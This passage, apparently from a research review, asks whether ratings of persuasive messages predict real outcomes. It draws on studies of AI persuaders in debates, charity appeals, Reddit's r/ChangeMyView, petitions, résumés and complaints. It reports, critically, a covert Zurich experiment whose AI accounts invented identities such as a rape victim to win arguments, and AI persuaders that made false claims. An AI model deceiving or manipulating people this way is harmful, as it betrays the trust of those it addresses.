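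The experiments had too few readers per message to give a reliable message-level correlation. Study 1 used 600 posts, and the 576 that addressed a particular type of person had fewer than five readers each on average. The design is good for comparing AI posts with human posts as groups, but not for finding the best post.

### Conversations with experts

The human writers in those experiments were not professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders, though in live conversations instead of single messages. Participants in Britain stated their view on a policy, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who tried to change it, and then stated their view again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

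One group of opponents was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a 100-point scale. Its lead was 5.9 points over 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public.

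Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After the coaching, the AI led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the coached debaters' speed and message length, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without limits, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the average change in attitudes (R² = 0.89), even though participants rarely noticed which claims were false.

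A writing assistant may therefore have less of an advantage than these conversations suggest, because the food bank's manager has no time limit and can spend an afternoon on an email of any length. In the charity experiments, the AI won even though the posts were only about 36 words long. But its opponents there were students and members of the public, so that result conflicts with the tie less than it first appears to.

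The limits made the AI less persuasive, and most of the ratings participants gave after each conversation also favored the version without them. The limited version scored about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned, and about 6 or 7 points lower for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable. But it scored 7.5 points higher for seeming human, so a developer who chose between the versions on that rating would have picked the less persuasive one.

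These conditions are unusually favourable for using ratings to predict persuasion, because the raters were also the recipients and gave their ratings just after the attempt to persuade them. Someone whose view has just shifted has a good reason to say that the arguments were strong, while a paid worker comparing two drafts has no such experience to report.

In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual gifts achieve. In the experiments on attitudes, it had supplied as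 much information as possible, but this approach had been less effective at getting people to act in earlier experiments on petitions.

Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about techniques that might encourage giving. The higher-rated side again raised more money, but the ratings were so uniform that they give little evidence of why. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who felt convinced may have given higher marks for everything. A reward model trained on such answers could learn which conversation was better without learning which technique raised the money.

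Most of the change in attitudes did not last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on giving was still detectable. The food bank can still gain a gift from a short-lived effect, but it shouldn't assume that the same conversation will bring the donor back next year.

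Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a commentary for the research organization Forethought, accepts that AI won these contests but doubts that it persuades as well elsewhere. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between the median person and the median professional, mainly because its visible effects on the world seem too small for anything better. Small visible effects are weak evidence about the quality of the messages, since AI could write excellent appeals that few people read. But the experiments do differ from a mailing list, since the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and involved paid participants.

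### Ratings and live results on one forum

Researchers have also tested AI arguments on people who had not signed up for a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members that other researchers had already studied using ratings. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a *delta*. A delta is still a self-report, but it comes from the recipient of the argument rather than an onlooker.

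OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a 2025 safety report on one of its models, describes a test based on ratings. OpenAI collected old posts from the forum along with persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Evaluators then graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of humans, by which OpenAI means that a random AI reply had an 80 to 90 percent chance of getting a higher grade than a random human one.

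Dönmez and Falenska made the comparison harder for the AI by using only human comments that had earned deltas. For each of 100 posts, three raters read one of these comments and a reply by GPT-3.5, then chose the one more likely to change the poster's mind. The majority chose GPT-3.5's reply for 83 of the posts. The posters never saw GPT-3.5's replies, so the raters may have been right. But the human comments may have been at a disadvantage, since some came from longer exchanges and made less sense alone.

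The study suggests how the raters' preferences might differ from the posters'. Comments that earned deltas were more likely to convey knowledge than either other comments or the AI replies. The AI replies nearly always expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective." The raters preferred the AI's reply whether or not the human comment conveyed knowledge. They also tended to choose arguments they already agreed with, doing so in 37 of the 42 cases where agreement could have decided the choice. This makes them less suited to judging persuasion, because the poster begins by disagreeing.

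*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by researchers at the University of Zurich, describes an experiment in which AI accounts argued with real posters. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and no one on the forum knew that an AI was writing. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from the poster's past activity. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

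The first method earned deltas for 17 percent of its comments, the personalized method for 18 percent and the specially trained model for 9 percent. Human comments earned deltas 2.7 percent of the time. Compared with individual users who commented regularly, the first two methods ranked in the 98th and 99th percentiles.

Linch compares these percentiles with an earlier OpenAI result of about the 78th percentile for GPT-4o, and takes the difference as a sign that ordinary tests understate what AI can do. On its face, the live result did exceed the ratings. But the two tests differ in almost every respect:

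| | OpenAI | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Evaluators outside the discussion | The person who posted the opinion |
| Measure | A grade from 1 to 5 | A delta or no delta |
| Human comparison | Replies selected as persuasive | Direct replies in general |
| AI text | Replies from each model | The best of 16 drafts, according to an AI judge |
| Meaning of the percentile | Chance that an AI reply gets a higher grade than a human reply | Share of regular users with a lower success rate |

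The last difference alone makes the percentiles incomparable. Suppose we apply OpenAI's definition to the live test and draw one AI comment from the first method and one human comment at random. About 16 percent of the time only the AI comment earned a delta, and about 2 percent of the time only the human comment did. Otherwise they tie, nearly always because neither earned one. If each tie counts as half a win, the AI wins 57 percent of the time, which puts it in the 57th percentile by this definition, compared with the 98th by the other.

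The AI did better than typical human commenters on both ratings and deltas. The size of its advantage in the live test is less certain, because the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of the 1,061. If posters who were not persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high. But this probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Even if none of the missing posts would have produced a delta, the first method's rate would have been about 7.6 percent, nearly three times the human rate.

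The AI also used false identities, which an honest writer would not do. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Invented experience could make an argument much more persuasive, just as the food bank's assistant could presumably raise more money by inventing a hungry family. The experiment had no group of comments without invented experience.

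The specially trained model's 9 percent suggests that outcome data may not solve the problem. It was the only method trained on real deltas, yet it did about half as well as the one that saw only the post. But the training taught the model to imitate successful human comments, most of which came from people less persuasive than the other AI systems, and did not reward it for earning deltas itself. The comparison is also imperfect because the other two methods used three different models, while this one used only GPT-4o.

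The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after running it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, pointing out that OpenAI had studied the same forum without experimenting on its members. According to the CMV Mod Team, the university's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would examine such studies more strictly in future. But the commission also called the risks minimal and said it had no legal power to stop publication. The university defended publication on the grounds that the findings were important.

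That position did not last long after the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Reddit called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025). According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the company's top lawyer was considering legal action. The same article reported that the university now said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had carried out the study.

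Retraction Watch also quotes Sara Gilbert, a research director at Cornell University, on a different kind of harm. Gilbert asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The delta rate can't measure that loss of trust. A poster might award a delta in January, learn in April that a machine wrote the personal story that moved them, and be harder for anyone to persuade afterwards.

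## Changed minds and actions

A delta marks a changed mind, which is all that a commenter on r/ChangeMyView is trying to achieve, but the food bank's manager needs people to give. Attitude change is still a better measure than a rating because it shows a message's effect on its readers. If two drafts differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in their effect on attitudes, a survey with about 400 readers per draft would usually detect the difference. But the survey helps the manager only if the drafts that change the most minds also bring in the most gifts.

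### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test in two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, such as one to let people seeking asylum work and one to protect trees. They replaced two of the petitions for the second experiment.

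Most participants then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, about a fifth, were a control group that talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign. Those who did were counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and clicked a button. This is a much stricter test than asking people whether they would sign, although the researchers did not keep the names and email addresses, so a false name would presumably have counted too.

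The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used some newer models and a new set of persuasion strategies. The new strategies can't explain the whole increase, because the effect of instructing models to give facts about the issue, which both experiments tested, also rose from about 12 points to 16.

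The first experiment also measured other actions. Participants had a bonus of between £0.50 and £4, and those in the persuasive conversations gave about 8 pence more of it to the organization. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organization when they could have switched it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In a more tedious task, participants could raise 3 pence for the organization with each click, up to 100 clicks. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

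### Comparing attitudes with signatures

The conversations changed attitudes as well as behaviour, raising support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But a developer choosing between two ways of writing needs to know whether the one that changes attitudes more also leads to more action.

The first experiment combined five AI models with three types of instruction, making 15 kinds of persuasive conversation. The model was instructed to give facts about the issue, give facts about the organization, or follow one of 200 other persuasion prompts chosen at random. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much each kind of conversation affected support for the petition and signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero. Both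 are calculated much like the message-level correlation, but across kinds of conversation instead of messages.

Participants also reported how much they had learned. In the first experiment, the kinds of conversation that people found more informative changed attitudes more (correlation 0.87) but did not produce more signatures (correlation −0.15). The correlations were nearly the same in the second experiment. A reward model that predicted these reports would therefore have predicted attitude change well, but not signing.

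The strategy of supplying facts came from research on attitudes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and found that giving information was the most effective approach. In the first petition experiment, facts about the issue also raised support more than the random prompts did, by 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.07. But both raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 points for facts and 13 for the random prompts.

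In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). A combined strategy, in which the AI could use any of the others, was best for signatures (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through increasingly specific commitments (20.6 points).

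A developer who picked a strategy by its effect on attitudes could easily have picked facts about the issue, which would have gained about 16 signatures per 100 conversations instead of 24. Picking at random would have gained about 20. So if an untrained assistant used the eight strategies equally often, training it to change attitudes could have slightly reduced the number of signatures it gained. The first experiment shows no such drop, however, since facts and random prompts did about equally well there.

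### How uncertain the correlations are

A correlation calculated from 15 points is very imprecise. The usual way to find a confidence interval begins by converting the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

For r = 0.05, z is also about 0.05, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.289 when n is 15. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z from −0.516 to 0.616, which converts back to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. The same calculation gives the following intervals for the other results.

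| Effects compared | Number of conditions | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support and signing | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Support and signing | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Reported learning and support | 15 | 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| Reported learning and signing | 15 | −0.15 | −0.61 to 0.39 |

If the true correlation were 0.55, choosing by attitudes would capture more than half of the available gain in signatures. If it were −0.47, choosing by attitudes would be worse than choosing at random. The interval also includes 0.25, the correlation equivalent to O'Keefe's 58 percent for ratings. The petition experiments therefore can't show whether attitudes predict action better or worse than ratings predict attitudes, but they make it unlikely that ranking conversations by attitudes would give nearly the same order as ranking them by signatures.

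Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 15 conditions as independent when some share a model or an instruction. Each condition also had only about 430 people, so its signing rate has a standard error of roughly two percentage points. If the true differences between conditions were also just a few points, this sampling error could make a real correlation look much weaker than it is.

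Noise is a weaker explanation for the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. The standard test for differences between the eight strategies gave a value of 22.42, when chance alone would give about 7. This implies that roughly two thirds of the variation in their effects on signing was real. Correcting the 0.18 for the remaining third would raise it only slightly, so the experiment's main weakness is that it compared only eight strategies.

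The evidence about learning is stronger. In the first experiment, the interval for learning's correlation with attitudes doesn't overlap the one for its correlation with signing. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance only for the second experiment, where the pattern appeared again. We can therefore be fairly confident that informative conversations have an advantage specifically in changing attitudes, but less confident that attitudes in general fail to predict signing.

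The strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some did not change attitudes significantly. The weakest strategy increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the strongest. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from something the conversations shared, perhaps simply that an AI spent several minutes discussing the petition and urging people to sign. If the same is true of fundraising emails, including a clear request may matter more than choosing among four drafts that all contain one.

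### Persuading doubters and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from political science between *persuasion*, which changes the minds of people who are not yet convinced, and *mobilization*, which gets people who already agree to act. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among participants who had not initially supported the petition, and the effects on behaviour among those who had.

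The researchers checked whether committed supporters' attitudes changed little because they had no room to move up the seven-point scale, and concluded that this did not account for the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, though, and it shows who responded to the conversations on average. The pattern could explain the missing correlation only if the strategies also differed in which of these groups they affect.

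That could happen on a mailing list. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 people on the food bank's list already support it strongly and 2,000 have doubts. One email explains how the charity spends its money, which raises the doubters' support by one point out of ten and brings in five gifts. Another reminds supporters that they meant to give on payday and includes a link. It changes nobody's opinion but brings in eight gifts. The first email raises average support by 0.2 points and the second doesn't raise it at all. The first would therefore score higher in a survey of attitudes, even though it brings in fewer gifts.

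For other messages, persuasion may be the harder and more important part. An employer reading a stranger's application has no existing support to mobilize, and hiring someone is a much bigger commitment than typing a name and an email address. The researchers note that signing takes relatively little effort and that they paid people to take part in the conversations. Attitudes might predict action better when a recipient has to be convinced before doing anything, but we can't tell from petitions whether they do.

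### The case for asking about intentions

Much broader evidence supports testing messages with surveys. O'Keefe, whose earlier review cast doubt on ratings, is more optimistic about measures of actual persuasion. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) used 317 studies to compare the effects of 22 message variations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" across the three kinds of measure. Intentions predicted especially well which message would have more effect on behaviour, and O'Keefe recommends them as a convenient and accurate way to test messages in advance.

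O'Keefe's evidence seriously challenges any claim that attitudes and actions are unrelated, since it comes from hundreds of studies and the petition results come from two. But when all the effects are small, techniques can have similar effects on attitudes and behaviour and still rank differently on each. Suppose that telling a story has an advantage of 0.10 on attitudes and 0.08 on behaviour, while stressing losses has an advantage of 0.08 on attitudes and 0.10 on behaviour. Ranking the techniques by their effect on attitudes would put them in the wrong order for behaviour. The mistake would make very little difference, so O'Keefe's advice could still be sound for a campaign planner.

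The two bodies of evidence may also concern different kinds of choice. Several of the petition strategies aimed to get people to act on an opinion they already held, for example by having them plan when to act. We should expect such strategies to increase signing without increasing support. Attitudes may be a reasonable guide to action when drafts differ mainly in how they argue for the same request. But a writing assistant can also produce drafts that make it easier to act, and attitudes are likely to mislead when one of these is compared with a draft that argues.

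Asking about intentions could capture some of what attitude questions miss. The petition correlations used support for the petition, whereas O'Keefe recommends asking people what they intend to do. For the food bank, "Will you give this week?" is therefore probably a better test question than "How much does the food bank deserve support?"

### Trust and giving in conversations with chatbots

Two studies of charity chatbots compare people's opinions of the chatbot with how much they donated. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o bot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The bot was optimistic for about half of them and pessimistic for the rest. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate and answered questions about the bot.

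Participants rated the optimistic bot as more trustworthy, competent and benevolent. Those who met it gave an average of €5.42, compared with €4.82 for the pessimistic bot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Genç and colleagues conclude that the bot's attitude influenced trust but not donations. The claim about donations is too strong, because the reported averages and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of about −€0.17 to €1.37, so the optimistic bot may well have raised more money.

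The follow-up, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), tested eight bots on 360 people. Each bot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants again considered the pessimistic bots less trustworthy and less competent, but this time they donated slightly more when the bot was pessimistic. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance and accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in donations. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight bots overall.

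Optimism got better ratings in both studies, but donations leaned towards optimism in one and pessimism in the other. The studies therefore give little reason to think that pessimism raises more money. A developer who trained a bot to be trusted would probably make it more optimistic without reliably affecting donations.

Yet in both studies, people who thought better of the bot also gave more. In the second, each extra point of perceived competence went with €0.92 more in donations, and each extra point of trust with €0.97 more. The pessimistic bots scored 0.37 points lower on competence and 0.22 points lower on trust. If higher ratings caused larger gifts at those rates, pessimism should have cost

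0.37 × €0.92 + 0.22 × €0.97 ≈ €0.55

per person. Instead, the pessimistic bots received a little more. O'Keefe's invented data showed how a strong correlation among individuals can hide the opposite ranking of messages, and this may be a mild real example. The timing of the questions makes the individual correlation even harder to interpret. Participants rated the bot after choosing a donation, so someone who had just given it €8 had a reason to decide that it was trustworthy.

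Genç and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they did not test. The pessimistic bots may have lowered people's mood, and people gave to feel better. If so, a bleak email could raise money today but make its readers less willing to open the next one. However, nobody in either study gave away their own money, and people may give a virtual €10 more freely than a real one.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, cite both charity studies as evidence that people's opinions of an AI need not match its effect on them. They therefore measured ratings and attitudes separately. In their study, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size while they argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it.

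Before participants knew that the chatbot was adapting to them, they rated the adaptive version 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adaptive one on a seven-point scale. The version they rated higher was also more effective at changing their opinions, moving them 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position over the whole study.

After the researchers revealed the sensing halfway through each session, ratings fell and the adaptive version's lead shrank to 0.33 points, but attitudes moved about as much as before. People who learn how a message works on them may rate it lower without becoming any harder to persuade. However, every participant learned about the sensing at the same point, so Wei and colleagues can't separate the effect of knowing from the effect of having already argued with a chatbot twice. With only 24 participants, they could also have missed a moderate change in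 how far attitudes moved.

Their interviews suggest a simpler reason for ratings and attitudes to differ. One participant did not change their opinion because it was already very strong, but told the researchers, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid." Someone with an opinion that strong can honestly give a high rating to a message that was never going to change their mind.

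## Results outside paid studies: applications, complaints and campaigns

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, so they read every message. An employer with fifty applications for one job can skip most of them, and a voter can delete a text after the first line. Several teams have counted the hires, refunds or replies that followed when people used writing tools to write to recipients like these.

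Most of these studies compare people with and without a writing tool, so they can't directly show a shortfall or a reversal. But the tools mostly supplied qualities that raters like, such as clean grammar, clear structure and close attention to what the reader had asked for. The results give some idea of whether those qualities also persuade recipients with something at stake.

### Better writing in résumés

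The largest experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), took place before ChatGPT existed. It included 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in June and July 2021. The platform randomly gave half of them a writing aid for the profile that would serve as their résumé. The aid underlined spelling and grammar mistakes and suggested changes to wording, tone and style.

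About 195,000 of these people completed a profile and passed the platform's checks. Among them, those who had the aid were 8 percent more likely to get hired (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 percent). They did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher wages, so the difference seems to come from how employers responded to the résumés.

van Inwegen and colleagues wanted to know why employers responded this way. On what they call the clarity view, good writing makes it easier to see what a worker can do. On the signaling view, good writing is itself evidence of ability, so an aid that fixes everyone's grammar would trick employers into hiring worse workers. Employers on the platform privately rate each worker when a job ends. The average was 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the aid and 8.835 for those who did not, which van Inwegen and colleagues take as evidence for clarity.

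This test is weaker than it looks. If the aid increased hiring by 8 percent, only about 7 percent of the hires in the aided group were extra ones, so any disappointment with them would have little effect on the group's average score. The confidence interval for that average goes down to 8.74, which is what it would be if the extra workers scored about 1.3 points less than the rest. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the extra workers and the rest, but that seems optimistic.

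We also can't tell from the experiment whether total hiring rose. If every extra job went to someone with the aid at the expense of someone without it, hiring would have risen by about 4 percent among those with the aid and fallen by about 4 percent among those without it. van Inwegen and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because newcomers compete mainly with established workers, who were not in the experiment. If so, the established workers may have lost the jobs instead.

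### Complaints to financial companies

Someone at the company has to deal with each complaint, which is not true of job applications. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analyzed 1,134,512 complaints that American consumers made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, between March 2015 and March 2024. They counted a complaint as likely AI-written only if a detection program gave it a score of at least 99 percent. The share of likely AI-written complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 percent in March 2024.

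After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3 percent of complaints likely written with AI and 39.9 percent of those likely written without it. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the 9.4-point gap is not necessarily an effect of AI.

To estimate that effect, Shin and colleagues used *instrumental variables*, factors that make people more likely to use AI but should not otherwise affect the company's decision. They chose two characteristics of the consumer's zip code: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. AI use was higher where either share was higher. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), using only the differences in AI use that these characteristics predict and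 controlling for the complaint's subject.

This method fails if the two characteristics affect relief in some other way. Shin and colleagues checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither characteristic predicted relief. This supports the method, but it doesn't rule out another change in the same areas at about the same time. For example, ChatGPT may have prompted complaints from people who would not otherwise have complained, and their cases may have been different.

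Shin and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with 1,010 people who played the part of complaint handlers. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants rated how likely they were to offer compensation, using a seven-point scale. Ratings were higher for the edited complaints by 0.31 points in the first experiment, by 0.32 in the second, whose participants had worked in finance, and by 0.17 in the third, where edited and unedited complaints were the same length.

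In an earlier pilot study, edits of this kind raised ratings of clarity, coherence and professionalism by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The edits thus improved people's opinion of the prose several times as much as their willingness to pay. Both increased, though, so a developer who trained on clarity ratings would probably still help people get refunds.

In another pilot study, Shin and colleagues compared ratings with real decisions. They showed 216 people complaints from a set of 108 made before 2022, half of which had won money, and asked how likely they would be to offer compensation. The average answer was 4.75 for successful complaints and 4.20 for unsuccessful ones. The reported standard error implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A random rating of a successful complaint would then be higher than a random rating of an unsuccessful one about 59 percent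 of the time, counting each tie as half. Averaging the ten or so ratings each complaint received would distinguish the two groups more reliably.

Ratings of these 108 complaints predicted a real outcome across messages, which is some of the best evidence against a strong version of Premise 1. But the complaints described different problems, so a rater could do well just by noticing that a bank had charged someone twice and still be no help in choosing between two drafts about the same charge. The raters were also asked what they would do as the recipient, which is an unusually good question.

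### What a tailored letter used to show

A complaint handler mainly needs to know what went wrong. An employer reading a cover letter also wants to know what sort of person wrote it, and the letter can be evidence of this even if it contains no useful facts. The economist Michael Spence described this mechanism, *signaling*, in 1973. If a task is easier or more worthwhile for able people, they are more likely than others to do it, so employers can infer ability from whether someone did it. Tailoring a letter to a job is such a task, as long as it takes effort.

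Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job responded to the job post, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals also took more effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully, so employers had good reason to prefer them.

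After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailored proposals no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort to write.

A tool can help its first users and later help no one. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications, 20 from strong workers and 80 from weak ones, and has time for ten interviews. Tailoring a letter takes an hour, and 15 of the strong workers and 10 of the weak ones do it. The employer interviews ten of those 25, chosen at random. Then one more weak worker gets a tool that tailors letters instantly, and later everyone does.

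| | Nobody has the tool | One weak worker has it | Everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters | 25 | 26 | 100 |
| Chance of an interview with a tailored letter | 40% | 38% | 10% |
| Chance of an interview with a generic letter | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Average number of strong workers interviewed | 6 | 5.8 | 2 |

The first user's chance of an interview rises from zero to 38 percent. Once everyone has the tool, the employer learns nothing from tailoring, so the employer ignores the letters and picks any ten applicants. Using the tool then gives nobody an advantage over sending a generic letter. Weak workers as a group still get more interviews than before, but only because the employer can no longer tell them from strong ones. A trial that gave the tool to one applicant would accurately measure that applicant's gain, but it would be almost no help in estimating the gain when everyone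 has the tool.

### What happened when the tool arrived

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the April 2023 launch of the same platform's AI Bid Writer, which wrote a cover letter for a particular job post with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The data covered 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, about 51 per job.

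Cui and colleagues measured the tool's effect on individual workers with a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. They compared 3,853 workers who gained access to the tool with 14,395 who did not. Access increased tailoring, measured by the keyword overlap between letter and job post, by 0.16 standard deviations, while using the tool increased it by 1.31.

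The gain in results is much less certain. Access raised the chance that an employer would contact the worker by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2 percent of the starting rate. But this estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Cui and colleagues, who call the result suggestive, found that even modest departures from that assumption could explain it.

The change across the whole market was clearer. Before the tool, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average was about 17 percent more likely to win the job. Afterward, the link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and being hired disappeared. The tool wrote only about 17 percent of all letters, but tailoring also lost about a third of its value in letters written without it, because employers could not reliably tell which letters came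 from the AI.

The decline began in the first month. It was larger among employers who had recently hired on the platform (51 percent) than among those who had not (29 percent), perhaps because the recent hirers knew what applications used to look like. But the study has no unaffected market for comparison, and GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so AI writing in general may have caused the decline, rather than this one tool.

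Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which became 22 percent better at predicting whom they contacted. Total interviews, hires and completed jobs did not visibly change, but a steady number of hires doesn't show that employers are still choosing the right people. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, yet total hiring fell by only 1.5 percent. A shift to reputation may also make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

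These results add another reason, unrelated to raters' taste, why ratings and outcomes can differ. A rater judges a letter on its own or against one alternative, but its success also depends on the other letters the employer receives. Past outcomes can mislead developers in the same way. A reward model trained on hires from early 2023 would have learned, correctly, that tailoring a letter helps applicants get hired, but within weeks the model would have overvalued tailoring.

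Workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI-drafted letters within a minute of clicking the button. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44 percent. Cui and colleagues warn that this may not be cause and effect, since people probably spend longer on jobs that suit them. If it is partly causal, the benefit may come from details that only the worker can add.

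### Better letters without more interviews

Nejad, Musillo and colleagues describe two field experiments in *Labor Market Signals* (2026). According to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), some jobseekers had access to ChatGPT while writing their cover letters and others did not, and recruiters from Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo evaluated the letters. ChatGPT improved the letters on average, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations.

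Nejad and colleagues' explanation is that ChatGPT mainly improved standard passages, such as the introduction and closing, while recruiters cared more about personal motivation and clear writing. ChatGPT also reduced grammatical errors but made the letters harder to read by using longer words. The study's result supports Premise 1 more directly than the Freelancer.com data do, because quality rose and invitations did not. An overall quality score can reward an assistant for polishing the part of a letter that matters least. A food bank's assistant could likewise improve an appeal's greeting and sign-off without giving anyone a reason to donate.

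Better résumés led to more hires, but better cover letters did not. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. AI makes applications a better guide to who is an expert if it improves experts' applications more than non-experts', and a worse guide if it improves non-experts' applications more.

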